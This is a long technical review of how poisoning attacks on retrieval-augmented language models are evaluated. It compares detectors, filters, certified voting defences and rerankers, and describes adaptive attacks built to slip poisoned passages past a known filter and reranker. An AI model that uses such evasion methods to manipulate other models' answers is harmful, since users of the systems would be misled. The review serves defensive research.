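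This doesn't prove that D-SCAN uses length, and its lower scores suggest that it doesn't exploit the cue fully. But length does enter its features. Suppose every passage receives the same total attention and the two poisoned ones have 140 words each. Their densities are then lower than the others', and the entropy falls from 1.609 to 1.597 even though no passage gets more attention than another. The entropy fell much further in the earlier example, to 1.43, so length probably isn't the whole explanation for the pattern. Cutting the poisoned passages to 100 words each and rerunning the test would show how much of the result depends on length.

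### Three tests that go by the name of generalisation

A claim that a detector generalises across models can refer to any of three experiments. In a retraining test, the evaluator trains a new detector for each answering model, so only the method carries over. In a cross-dataset test, the evaluator trains the detector on some datasets and tests it on another, but keeps the same answering model. In a transfer test, the evaluator keeps the trained detector and its threshold and changes the answering model.

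| Test | What changes after training | RevPRAG | D-SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Nothing, since each model gets its own detector | Five models | One model |
| Cross-dataset | The questions and the corpus | Not reported | Not reported |
| Transfer | The answering model | Not reported | Not reported |

RevPRAG's strong results across five models therefore come from retraining. They show that the training method works on several open models of up to 13 billion parameters. The latest preprint version has no cross-dataset test and no test on a model absent from training. Ren and colleagues name only one answering model, Llama-3.1-8B.

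The missing cross-dataset test matters because an operator's documents will be a new dataset to the detector. When training and test questions come from the same collection, they share a style, a corpus and a method of writing poison, and the detector can learn any of these. A simple version of the test would be to train the detector on NQ and HotpotQA, then measure its miss rate and FPR on MS MARCO without changing the threshold.

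RevPRAG did much worse on HotpotQA in Ren and colleagues' test than in Tan and colleagues'. With Llama3-8B, Tan and colleagues reported 97.3% detection at an FPR of 1.7%, which implies an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.973 × (1 − 0.017), or about 0.96. Ren and colleagues got 0.71 with a closely related model. They used a different retriever, and their test included failed attacks, which RevPRAG was not built to catch. Kumar and Sahaym found no released code for RevPRAG, so Ren and colleagues' version may also differ from the original in ways that hurt its performance. It's hard to tell how much each of these causes contributed, but RevPRAG evidently carries over to other settings less well than the five-model table suggests.

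A RevPRAG detector trained on one language model's activations often can't be tested on another's. GPT2-XL has 48 layers with 1,600 values each, while Llama2-7B has 32 layers with 4,096 each, so activations from one don't fit a detector trained on the other. Mistral-7B has the same number and width of layers as Llama2-7B, but the two models were trained separately, so the same position in a layer doesn't have the same meaning in both.

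D-SCAN's features are easier to move, since any model of this type has attention weights and an entropy can be computed from them. The threshold may still be wrong. In this invented example, model B normally gives more attention to the passages at the end of the prompt:

| Model | Passages | Attention shares | Entropy | Flagged below 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clean | 0.22, 0.20, 0.20, 0.19, 0.19 | 1.61 | No |
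| A | Two poisoned | 0.35, 0.35, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.43 | Yes |
| B | Clean | 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40 | 1.46 | Yes |
| B | Two poisoned | 0.45, 0.35, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 | 1.26 | Yes |

The poisoned set has the lower entropy under both models, but a threshold that works for model A flags everything under model B. An operator who checked the threshold on model B could fix this by changing it to about 1.35. Dahal and Xiong kept their thresholds fixed when they switched to Mistral-7B, but their detectors use only the retrieved passages, so this problem could not have occurred.

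Retraining the detector for every new model is feasible. RevPRAG's network needs only about 20 seconds per pass through 1,000 training examples, but the operator must also attack the new model often enough to collect poisoned answers. If the attack succeeds on 20% of questions, collecting 1,500 poisoned answers takes 7,500 attacked questions, so the detector is hardest to build for models that resist poisoning well.

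The attacker has less work to do when the operator changes models. *Confundo* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned to write poison, and that model's texts succeeded 86% to 92% of the time on answering models that were not used in the fine-tuning, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experiment tested only the attack, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so the result doesn't show how a defence would perform on the newest models.

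### Ten answering models, with no defence switched on

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues has the broadest comparison of answering models. They ran their attacks on ten models from several companies, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-4-Scout and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using NQ and its two expansions. All ten were vulnerable, but Claude was markedly more resistant than the rest, especially to targeted poisoning.

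This comparison varies the model for the attacks but runs all seven defences with GPT-4o-mini, so it can't show whether TrustRAG would still outperform RobustRAG with Claude or Llama-4 writing the answers. The order could well change, because TrustRAG relies more on the model's memory than RobustRAG does.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result is encouraging because it suggests, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, that training can make a model less likely to accept false text in its context. But its ASR might also be lower because it could already answer more of the questions without the retrieved text, or because it refused more often. The result covers one model from early 2025 and may not apply to its successors.

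The model that wrote the poison matters as well. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write it by default, and black-box PoisonedRAG then succeeded on 62% of NQ questions with GPT-4o-mini answering. They repeated the attack with three other writers and got these ASRs:

| Writer of the poison | GPT-4o-mini answers | GPT-4.1-mini answers | GPT-4 answers | GPT-4.1 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 73% | 72% | 63% | 73% |
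| GPT-4 | 79% | 82% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 84% | 81% | 84% |

With GPT-4o-mini answering, using a better model to write the poison raised the ASR by 22 points. With poison written by GPT-4.1, the four answering models differed by at most three points. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the poison, it often failed to produce a text that worked, even after the maximum number of attempts. All four answering models come from OpenAI, so it remains unclear whether Claude's lead would hold against better-written poison. An evaluator who compares answering models should use at least one strong model to write the poison.

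Cost is the main reason for using a weak language model. Zhang and colleagues estimated that one run of the attack on NQ costs about $10 with GPT-4o-mini, $96 with GPT-4.1 and $390 with GPT-4, and they had 15 datasets.

### When the model is no longer available

They made these extra runs because they could not repeat the original experiment. Zou and colleagues measured their black-box ASR of 97% on NQ with PaLM 2. By 2025 Google had retired that model and closed access to it, so nobody outside the company could check whether the benchmark's lower figure was due to the model or to something else.

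The closest available comparison is GPT-4, which Zou and colleagues also tested. When GPT-4 both wrote the poisoned text and answered the questions, they judged the answers themselves and found an ASR of 92%. Zhang and colleagues measured 80% with an LLM judge. The prompt, questions and similarity measure also differed, and a hosted model can change while keeping its name, so the remaining gap has no single explanation.

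Zou and colleagues included the open-weight models LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, so anyone with a copy of those weights can still run the same test. But the benchmark's defence results depend on GPT-4o-mini, and OpenAI decides how long that model stays available. Evaluators who use a hosted model can at least publish every answer it gave, so that others can rescore the answers after the provider withdraws the model.

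### What the model knows without retrieval

Comparing models or defences fairly also requires measuring how many of the target questions each model answers correctly without any passages. If a model correctly answers that the lighthouse opened in 1874 without a passage, it may be less likely to answer 1912 when a passage gives that year.

Let *k* be the share of target questions the model can answer from memory, and suppose that an attack succeeds on 40% of those and on 90% of the others. Then

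ASR = 0.4*k* + 0.9(1 − *k*)

A model that can answer 80% of the questions without retrieval has an ASR of 50%, and one that can answer 30% has an ASR of 75%. The first model's ASR is lower only because it can answer more of the questions. The two models have the same ASR on questions they can answer, and the same ASR on questions they can't. On a company's private files, where *k* is close to zero for both, they would do equally badly. Reporting the ASR separately for the two kinds of question would show this.

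Defences that consult the model's memory gain even more from what it knows. In this invented case, a defence removes every passage when it detects an attack, and the model then answers from memory:

| Accuracy | Well-informed model | Poorly informed model |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75% | 30% |
| Clean passages | 85% | 80% |
| Poisoned passages, no defence | 20% | 10% |
| Poisoned passages, with defence | 75% | 30% |

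The defence appears to add 55 percentage points with one model and 20 with the other, but it adds nothing with either when compared with no retrieval. It can still be worth having because the system keeps its retrieved passages on questions that nobody attacks. On attacked questions, however, the system does no better than the model answering from memory.

The benchmark's results for TrustRAG look much like this. These are accuracies on NQ with GPT-4o-mini, where the prompt-injection attack gives the model a direct instruction to output the target answer:

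| Attack | No defence | AstuteRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box PoisonedRAG | 27% | 39% | 68% |
| White-box PoisonedRAG | 25% | 43% | 72% |
| Black-box prompt injection | 2% | 42% | 72% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 4% | 23% | 70% |

TrustRAG's accuracy is nearly the same under every attack, although the undefended accuracy ranges from 2% to 27%. This is further evidence that GPT-4o-mini was answering mostly from memory, and it suggests that the model knew about 70% of the answers. Zhang and colleagues report that the model scored 82% on these questions with clean passages, but they don't report its accuracy without passages, so this is an inference. If it is right, the system with AstuteRAG was less accurate under each of these attacks than it would have been without retrieval.

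The same question applies to systems that decide when to retrieve. FLARE, one of the systems in the benchmark, first has the model answer without passages and retrieves only if the answer's probability is low. It resisted the attacks well because it often skipped retrieval, which helps only on questions the model can already answer.

RevPRAG might depend on the model's memory too, since Tan and colleagues expect the signal to come from a conflict between the poison and what the model has learned. A model has learned nothing about a company's refund policy, so a false passage about it would cause no such conflict. Their results give some reason to doubt this explanation. GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019, can probably answer few HotpotQA questions without retrieval, yet RevPRAG detected 97.2% of the poisoned answers with it, about as many as with Llama3-8B. RevPRAG may be detecting something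 else, such as the way the poison is written. An evaluator could run the model without retrieval to find which questions it answers correctly, then compare RevPRAG's miss rate on those questions with its miss rate on the rest. Similar rates would count against the conflict explanation and make it more plausible that RevPRAG could work on private documents.

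## The attention-variance filter and attackers who know the defence

D-SCAN uses attention to flag a whole retrieved set, while *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) uses attention to find the individual passage to remove. Choudhary and colleagues also attacked their own filter with full knowledge of how it works, a test that few evaluations of RAG defences include.

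### Why one passage may draw most of the attention

Suppose one of ten retrieved passages gives 1912 as the year the lighthouse opened and the other nine don't. If the model still answers 1912, the answer probably came from that one passage. The model will often have given that passage much more attention than the others, especially the few words that state the date. Choudhary and colleagues treat this uneven attention as a pattern that existing attacks tend to produce, not as proof that the attention caused the answer.

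The attention-variance filter has the model answer from all ten passages and averages the attention weights over the model's layers. For each passage, it adds up the attention from the words of the answer to the words of the passage. If S(*t*) is this total for passage *t*, the passage's share in percent is

100 × S(*t*) / Σᵢ S(*i*)

S(*t*) can cover every word in the passage or only the five or ten words with the most attention. Counting only the top words stops a passage from scoring highly just because it is long.

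The filter then computes the variance of the ten shares. If the variance is above 26.2, the filter removes the passage with the highest share and measures the attention again. It stops when the variance is low enough or when it has removed the maximum number of passages, which the operator sets. In the main tests, that maximum was one, and the attacker also had one passage.

If one passage has a share of *s* percent and the other nine are equal, the variance is (*s* − 10)²/9, so the filter acts once *s* passes about 25%. Here are four invented cases:

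| Ten retrieved passages | Attention shares | Variance | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, several give 1874 | One at 16%, nine at 9.3% | 4 | Keeps all ten |
| One poisoned, model answers 1912 | Poisoned 40%, the rest 6.7% each | 100 | Removes the poisoned one |
| Clean, only one gives 1874 | That one 40%, the rest 6.7% each | 100 | Removes the only one with the answer |
| Five poisoned, five clean | Poisoned 14% each, clean 6% each | 16 | Keeps all ten |

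The method itself causes the false alarm in the third case, because a true passage also stands out if no other passage supports it. Choudhary and colleagues therefore assume that at least two clean passages support the right answer. They also assume that poisoned passages are a minority, which rules out the fourth case.

### Results against standard attacks

The tests used 100 questions from each of four datasets: NQ, HotpotQA, RealtimeQA (quiz questions about recent news) and a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA. The passages came from Google Search or Wikipedia. The five attacks were PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG, prompt injection and two others that plant false text. Choudhary and colleagues put one poisoned passage directly into each retrieved set, at a random position, so the tests don't measure whether a retriever would have selected it.

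These are results for Mistral-7B, with the filter counting all words. Each cell gives accuracy under attack, then ASR.

| Dataset and source | Attack | No defence | RobustRAG (keywords) | Attention filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, Google | PoisonedRAG | 50%, 23% | 55%, 6% | 57%, 9% |
| RealtimeQA, Google | Prompt injection | 52%, 27% | 54%, 6% | 65%, 2% |
| NQ, Google | PoisonedRAG | 52%, 9% | 49%, 1% | 53%, 4% |
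| NQ, Wikipedia | PoisonedRAG | 23%, 50% | 42%, 10% | 42%, 12% |
| HotpotQA, Wikipedia | PoisonedRAG | 15%, 75% | 43%, 25% | 49%, 14% |

The filter clearly works against these attacks, but its advantage over RobustRAG is less clear. Across the 30 main comparisons with Google passages, RobustRAG had a lower attack success rate than the filter in 23, but it also had lower accuracy in 17 of the 30. An operator who mainly wants to avoid planted falsehoods might reasonably choose RobustRAG.

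The filter's false-positive rate is fairly high. It removed a passage from 24% of clean retrieved sets on average, and from 36% on NQ, which amounts to at most 3.6% of clean passages there. Choudhary and colleagues accept the false alarms because losing one clean passage out of ten rarely changes the answer. With Google passages and Mistral-7B, clean accuracy fell from 72% to 64% on RealtimeQA and from 62% to 58% on NQ.

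Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold of 26.2 using clean RealtimeQA passages with Llama 2 as the answering model, and kept it for every other model and dataset. RevPRAG and D-SCAN lack this kind of transfer test. The FPR on RealtimeQA was 24% with Llama 2 and 26% with Mistral-7B, but on NQ it was 36% with both. The threshold carried over better to another model than to another dataset, at least for these two models. For GPT-4o, whose attention weights are not public, Mistral-7B supplied the attention scores. The ASR under PoisonedRAG on RealtimeQA still fell from 27% to 9%, so the filter doesn't always need access to the answering model.

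The number of words the filter counts matters a lot on Wikipedia passages. With Llama 2 on NQ, prompt injection had an ASR of 86% without a defence, 46% when the filter counted all words and 6% when it counted only the top five. One likely reason is that the injected instruction was much shorter than a typical Wikipedia passage, so a long clean passage could collect more attention in total.

However, counting only the top five or ten words lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 16 percentage points with Llama 2 and Mistral-7B on the two Wikipedia datasets. When the filter counted all words, the reported accuracy exactly matched the undefended system's in all four combinations of model and dataset. Four exact matches are surprising given the filter's FPR, so a copying error is possible. The paper's average loss of 4% to 6% includes these four losses of zero.

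### An attacker who knows the filter

None of these attacks was designed to avoid drawing the model's attention. For the adaptive attack, Choudhary and colleagues gave the attacker the model's weights, the question, the other retrieved passages and the filter's rule. The attacker could revise each passage up to 100 times and test every revision on a copy of the system. The passage had to keep producing the target answer without setting off the filter.

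They tried two optimisation methods on 20 questions per dataset. The table gives the ASR of each method with the filter switched on.

| Answering model | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | RealtimeQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 15% and 35% | 30% and 20% | 10% and 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% and 20% | 25% and 15% | 35% and 25% |

The paper's headline figure is the maximum of 35% (seven of 20 questions), with a 95% Wilson interval of 18% to 57%. A real attacker could also try both methods on each question and use whichever worked. On NQ with Mistral-7B, that attacker would succeed on between 35% of questions, if the two methods' successes overlapped completely, and 60%, if they didn't overlap at all.

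Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the ASR stays below that of an undefended system, but the experiment doesn't establish this. They selected the 20 questions mainly from those on which earlier attacks had worked, so the undefended ASR on these questions would be higher than on the full 100. Comparing against the full 100 doesn't always favour the filter either, since PoisonedRAG had an ASR of only 9% on NQ with Mistral-7B and no defence. Running the adapted passages on the same 20 questions without the filter would show how much the filter lowers the ASR, if at all.

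The attack took an average of 1.7 to 5.2 hours per question, which would deter someone who wants to change thousands of answers but not someone with one valuable target. Faster attacks may exist. *InceptionRAG* reports an ASR of 72.3% on NQ under an attention-based defence, compared with at most 16.7% for earlier attacks. It also reports that larger models were more vulnerable to its attack.

### Failed attacks and transferred attacks

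Adaptive results give much stronger evidence when the attack succeeds than when it fails. If A is the set of all attacks within some budget, the number an operator cares about is

worst-case ASR of defence *d* = max over *a* in A of ASR(*a*, *d*)

The ASR of any single attack is a lower bound on the worst case. An ASR of 35% therefore shows that the worst case on those questions is at least 35%, and a low ASR may only mean that the evaluator didn't find a good attack.

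The same reasoning applies when an evaluator tunes an attack to one defence and reuses the texts on others. In this invented example, the numbers are ASRs:

| Attack tuned to | Against defence A | Against defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 60% | 20% |
| Defence B | 15% | 85% |

The worst known result is 60% for A and 85% for B, but an evaluator who ran only the first attack would conclude that B is three times as safe as A. Nobody designed that attack to beat B, so the 20% is only a lower bound on B's weakness.

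Kumar and Sahaym tested their own neural network on NQ against an attacker who knew its algorithm and thresholds but couldn't see inside it. The attacker could query the system as an ordinary user up to 500 times per passage, learning each time whether the passage had reached the prompt. The network missed 3.0% of the passages in their original form (without the target question) and 97.7% of the adapted ones.

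Kumar and Sahaym then ran the same passages through the other defences, which let through between 6.9% and 100% of them. They describe these rates as lower bounds because the attacker had not tuned the passages to those defences. The 6.9% also came from a defence that blocked almost every clean passage, so it doesn't show that the filter is robust. A fair comparison would test each defence against an attacker tuned to it, with the same 500 queries.

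### When an evasion counts

A passage that gets past a filter isn't necessarily a successful attack. Kumar and Sahaym require three things of a valid evasion:

- the retriever still returns the edited passage for its target question;
- the passage still makes the attacker's claim;
- the passage gets through the filter.

All three conditions must hold for the same passage. Suppose an attacker edits 100 passages about the lighthouse and 90 get through the filter. The retriever returns 50 of those 90, and 40 of the 50 still give 1912, so the attacker has 40 valid evasions. Reporting only the miss rate would make the attack look more than twice as effective as it is, so Kumar and Sahaym report retrieval survival next to each miss rate.

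The adaptive attack on the attention filter meets the second and third conditions, and its ASR is stricter than the second because the model must give the target answer. It doesn't test the first condition, because Choudhary and colleagues placed each adapted passage directly in the retrieved set, in the last position. The 35% is therefore the success rate for passages already in the top ten, and an attack that also had to get its passage retrieved could succeed less often.

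### RobustRAG's certificate

Testing more attacks can raise the highest known ASR against a defence but cannot prove an upper limit on it. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, designed RobustRAG so that they could prove such a limit. They certify a question if they can prove that the system will answer it correctly whatever the attacker writes in up to *k*′ of the *k* retrieved passages. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions with this guarantee.

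Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. The model answers from each passage separately, and the system returns the most common answer. Suppose the system retrieves five passages about the lighthouse and one of them is poisoned (*k*′ = 1). The poisoned passage pushes out the lowest-ranked clean one, leaving four clean votes, and the attacker does best by using the poisoned vote for the runner-up. The right answer is safe only if its lead among the clean votes is greater than *k*′.

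| Clean votes for 1874 | Clean votes for 1912 | No answer | After one poisoned vote for 1912 | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 to 1 for 1874 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 to 2 for 1874 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 to 2 | No |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 to 0 for 1912 | No |

If these four rows were four test questions, certified accuracy would be 50%. In the last row, no attacker can change the outcome, but the system's answer is wrong. The evaluator can calculate certified accuracy from only the clean passages and the right answer, without running an attack.

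Votes are harder to count when answers are free text, because "1874" and "it opened in 1874" should count as the same vote. RobustRAG therefore counts keywords. Suppose it keeps keywords that appear in at least two answers, and the attacker controls one passage. It always keeps keywords from two or more clean answers and never keeps a keyword that only the poisoned passage produces. The attacker can therefore affect only whether it keeps keywords that appear in exactly one clean answer. The evaluator has the model answer with every possible combination of those keywords, and certifies the question only if every answer is right. If there are more than about 15 such keywords, the evaluator counts the question as uncertified without trying the combinations.

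Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions per dataset with ten passages from Google and one of them poisoned. These are the results for Llama 2, with keyword counting for the two free-text datasets:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, RobustRAG | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under two real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% | Not reported |
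| RealtimeQA | 61% | 64% | 34% | 64% |
| NQ | 57% | 56% | 31% | 55% |

The true worst-case accuracy lies between the last two columns. On RealtimeQA, a proof shows that an attacker with one passage cannot push accuracy on these questions below 34%, and the worst attack anyone tried left it at 64%. The gap is wide because the proof covers every possible text, including many that no attacker could find. The attention filter has no such proof, so its lower limit is zero.

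The guarantee covers each certified question but not new ones. With 100 questions, the 95% interval for a certified accuracy of 34% is about 25% to 44%. The certificate also depends on the scoring rule, which counts an answer as right if it contains the reference answer, so an answer that gives both 1874 and 1912 would pass if either year were the reference.

### What the certificate assumes and costs

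The certificate depends on *k*′, the number of poisoned passages among those retrieved, not on how many are in the corpus. An operator cannot directly check how many reach the top ten. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, certified accuracy fell as *k*′ rose and reached zero when half of the retrieved passages were poisoned. They argue that one in ten is realistic for web search, where an attacker would struggle to take over most of the top results. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, PoisonedRAG poisoned a far larger share of the retrieved passages, so RobustRAG's ASR there neither confirms nor contradicts the certificate.

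The clean passages must also repeat the answer. If a company's refund policy appears in a single file, a poisoned passage can always match that file's one vote, and RobustRAG can't certify the question from the passages alone. The attention filter also has trouble with these questions because it may remove the only file that contains the answer.

Two papers report different effects of RobustRAG on accuracy without an attack. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, Xiang and colleagues measured 71% with keyword counting and 69% without a defence, while Choudhary and colleagues measured 56% and 72%. PoisonedRAG's success rate against the undefended system also differed, at 80% for Xiang and colleagues and 23% for Choudhary and colleagues. This may be partly because Xiang and colleagues repeated the poisoned text at least five times within a passage and Choudhary and colleagues only twice. The repetition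 can't explain the difference in accuracy without an attack, so the attention filter's reported advantage of up to 23 points over RobustRAG may depend partly on how each group ran RobustRAG.

RobustRAG answers from each passage separately, so it should be weak on questions that need several passages, such as those in HotpotQA. This weakness appeared under attack. With Wikipedia passages, prompt injection had an ASR of 21% on HotpotQA and 7% on NQ, probably because the poisoned passage was often one of the few that gave a complete answer. Choudhary and colleagues also write that RobustRAG's separate answers on HotpotQA are always "I don't know", but this doesn't fit well with their own results, in which its clean accuracy with Mistral-7B was 59%, compared with 51% for no defence.

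## Changing the corpus and adding a reranker

Most of the evaluations so far used Wikipedia or web pages as the corpus and passed the retriever's top results straight to the answering model. An operator's corpus may hold security advice, contracts or company reports, and many deployed systems rerank the results before passing them to the model. Both differences can change how well a defence appears to work.

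### The same attack on two corpora

The preprint *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, March 2026) treats the subject matter of the corpus as the main variable. One corpus had 67,941 questions and answers from Security Stack Exchange, a computer security forum. The other had 96,561 Wikipedia articles from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Thornton used the same embedding model for both.

The attacker inserts two texts about computer security. One is mostly ordinary advice, and the other contains harmful instructions. An attack counts as a success if the retriever fetches both texts for the target question but returns them for fewer than 30% of harmless questions, a condition Thornton calls stealth. This measures only retrieval, so the results aren't comparable with an ASR. The first comparison used nine attacks per corpus and the top ten passages:

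| Corpus | Both texts retrieved | Stealthy | Both conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Stack Exchange | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| FEVER | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

According to Thornton, words such as "bypass" are rare in an encyclopedia, so the retriever returns the poisoned texts for almost any question that touches on security. Competition from other documents also explains the pattern, since few Wikipedia articles discuss how to log in to a company's systems, while a security forum has thousands of posts on such subjects.

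Thornton's conclusion that on FEVER "the corpus itself is the defense" is too generous, because the retriever fetched both poisoned texts for every target question, so a user who asked one would still have been exposed. The result also depends on the attack being about a subject the corpus hardly covers. PoisonedRAG's false trivia fits Wikipedia well, and the retriever fetched it for only 0.3% of the untargeted questions Zou and colleagues tried. The nine attacks also came from only three scenarios, with three trials each, and the trials within a scenario mostly had the same outcome.

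### Why a detector did better on Wikipedia

Thornton tested four detectors on both corpora. The keyword detector looks for rare words, and the drift detector measures how far a text's embedding lies from the corpus average. The clustering detector looks for documents that the retriever returns together unusually often. The fourth, query pattern differential (QPD), compares how often the retriever returns a document for sensitive and for harmless questions. These are the best F1 scores:

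| Detector | FEVER | Security Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Drift | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Clustering | 0.182 | 0.003 |
| QPD | 0.632 | 0.171 |

The keyword detector averages the inverse document frequency of a text's words. For a word *w* that appears in *n* of *N* documents, this is

idf(*w*) = log(*N*/*n*)

Suppose the attack's vocabulary appears in one in 5,000 encyclopedia articles but in one in 20 posts on a security forum. The values are then 8.5 and 3.0. If clean texts average 4.0 in both corpora and a tenth of the poisoned text is attack vocabulary, the poisoned text averages 0.9 × 4.0 + 0.1 × 8.5 = 4.45 in the encyclopedia and 3.9 on the forum. It therefore stands out in the encyclopedia but looks slightly more ordinary than the average clean text on the forum.

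This detector would not help the museum with the lighthouse much, even though the museum's corpus is not technical, because a passage that gives the year as 1912 instead of 1874 otherwise uses the same words as a true one. An evaluator therefore has to consider how the attack's subject relates to the corpus, since whether the corpus is "general" or "technical" doesn't by itself determine how hard the poison will be to find.

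QPD's better result on FEVER is more surprising. QPD divides the number of a text's retrievals for sensitive questions by all its retrievals, so a score near 1 is suspicious. On FEVER the retriever also returned the poisoned texts for 50% to 70% of harmless questions, which should have lowered their scores. Perhaps QPD still did better because few clean articles are retrieved for security questions, while a forum has many genuine posts that are retrieved only for sensitive ones.

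The size of the keyword gap is doubtful. At an FPR of 0.1%, the keyword detector caught 100% of the poisoned texts on FEVER and 66.7% on the forum. All the detection rates Thornton reports at fixed FPRs are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each corpus had six poisoned texts. On the forum, the detector would then have caught four, missed two and raised 68 false alarms, giving an F1 of 8/78, or about 0.10. That is ten times the "best" score in the table, and it would reduce the gap from fortyfold to at most fourfold. With six texts per corpus, the difference between four and six catches could easily be chance. The explanation of why vocabulary matters is sound, but these numbers are too uncertain to show how much it matters.

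### Matching words as well as meanings

Thornton's main proposal is to change the retriever. A hybrid retriever combines the embedding similarity *v* with BM25, a standard score for matching words, here called *b*:

score = α*v* + (1 − α)*b*

Both parts run from 0 to 1 for each question. The retriever placed both poisoned texts in the top five for 19 of 50 attacks on the security forum when it used embeddings alone (α = 1), and for none when α was 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. The attacker had optimised the texts only for embedding similarity, so they shared too few words with the question.

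An attacker who optimised for both scores got both texts retrieved in all 25 trials at every setting. Between 20% and 44% of these attacks were also stealthy. Thornton describes this as partly getting around the defence and compares it with the original 38%, but that 38% is the rate for retrieval alone. Without hybrid retrieval, only 6% of the original attacks achieved both retrieval and stealth.

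The adapted attack also faced much less competition, because Thornton ran it on a sample of 2,000 documents and the original attack on all 67,941. Running the original attack on the same 2,000 would show how much of the adapted attack's success came from the smaller corpus. The recommended setting of α ≤ 0.5 is questionable too. The original attack failed just as often at 0.7, and the adapted attack was stealthy in only five of 25 trials there, compared with nine at 0.5 and eleven at 0.3.

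Hybrid retrieval would probably do little to stop black-box PoisonedRAG. The attack's passages open with the whole target question, so they should score well on word matching. Thornton tested a different attack, so this is a prediction.

### What a reranker does

Unlike the retriever, which encodes the question and each passage separately, a typical reranker, called a cross-encoder, reads the question together with one passage and scores the passage's relevance. This is usually more accurate but much slower, so a system might rerank only the 50 best candidates and give the top five to the answering model. A poisoned passage then has to rank highly with both the retriever and the reranker.

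*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, finds that reranking weakens earlier attacks. It also introduces a new attack that makes very small changes to readable false passages so that the reranker keeps them. This attack was more effective than earlier ones across several datasets, answering models and rerankers, and could work with a single poisoned passage.

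A separate preprint gives figures for a similar comparison. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, ran three published attacks and their own, CRCP, first with only a retriever and then with chunking and reranking added. Chunking means splitting documents into short pieces before indexing them. These are the ASRs on NQ with GPT-4o as the answering model:

| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
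|---|---|---|
| Black-box PoisonedRAG | 88% | 13% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90% | 15% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% |
| CRCP | 93% | 92% |

The pattern was the same on HotpotQA and MS MARCO and with five other answering models. The three earlier attacks had ASRs of 84% to 96% in the simple system and 12% to 37% in the full one.

These figures don't show how much of the fall the reranker caused, because the comparison added chunking at the same time. The chunking may also have weakened PoisonedRAG more than it usually would. A released passage, with its question, has about 37 words, or a little over 200 characters, so it would fit into one 512-character chunk. Nie and colleagues measured how much of a document's similarity to the question its best chunk keeps. A document that fits into one chunk keeps all of it, but the median for their PoisonedRAG documents was about 71% at 512 characters and 32%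 at 128. Their documents must have been longer than the released passages, which might be more effective against the same system.

The scoring also favours the attacker. The table reports an 88% ASR and 33% accuracy for PoisonedRAG in the simple system, so the scoring counted at least a fifth of the answers as both correct and successfully attacked. These ambiguous answers make the exact rates less reliable than they look, but the fall from 88% to 13% is too large for them to explain.

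### Which step stopped the attack

Testing a filter without a reranker can make the filter look more useful than it would be in a system that has one. Suppose an attack succeeds on 88 of 100 questions in a system without a reranker, and a new filter stops 78 of those 88 attacks. If an ordinary reranker alone would have reduced the 88 successes to 13, the filter could prevent at most 13 more attacks in a system that already has the reranker.

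The filter might stop only three of the 13 attacks that get past the reranker. It failed to stop the attacks on ten questions in the first test, and all ten could be among those 13. If none of them are, it would stop all 13. The first test doesn't show how many of the ten are among the 13, and even this range assumes that the filter behaves the same way once the reranker has changed the passages. To measure the filter's contribution, the evaluator has to run the system with the reranker alone and then with both.

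Such a test also needs an attack that can pass the reranker, because otherwise the ASR is already low and the filter has little left to prevent. In the full system, TrustRAG lowered CRCP's ASR on NQ with GPT-4o from 92% to 69%, and AstuteRAG lowered it to 73%, so most attacks still succeeded. An operator would get a very different impression from TrustRAG's ASR of 5% against PoisonedRAG in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, although the two tests also differ in answering model and scoring.

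Evaluators can overstate an attack even more by placing the altered text directly in the prompt. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise this practice in research on product recommendations, where the strongest attacks had reported success rates of around 80%. Altering a page to influence the answering model can also make the retriever or reranker less likely to select it, so they retested seven attacks with both in place. The adaptive attack on the attention-variance filter has the same limitation.

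A set-level filter's task also depends on whether it runs before or after the reranker. Before reranking, it might receive 50 candidates, of which five are poisoned, whereas afterwards it receives five passages, any number of which could be poisoned. A score-gap detector would need a new threshold if it used the reranker's scores, because they are on a different scale from the retriever's.

### How corpus size changes the test

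Corpora in these tests range from 2,000 documents to nearly nine million. Kumar and Sahaym used 21,000 to 33,530 passages per corpus and say the norm in this field is one to ten million.

The simplest effect of a larger corpus is that more clean passages can outrank a poisoned one. If one clean passage in 10,000 is more similar to the question than the poisoned passage is, two or three clean passages rank above it in a corpus of 24,295, and the poisoned passage still reaches the top five. In the full NQ corpus of 2,681,468 passages, about 268 rank above it, so the retriever never returns it.

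This calculation assumes that the small corpus is a random sample of the large one. If an evaluator instead keeps the passages closest to each question and drops only unrelated text, the competition hardly changes. Two corpora of the same size can be very different tests, so evaluators should report how they chose the passages.

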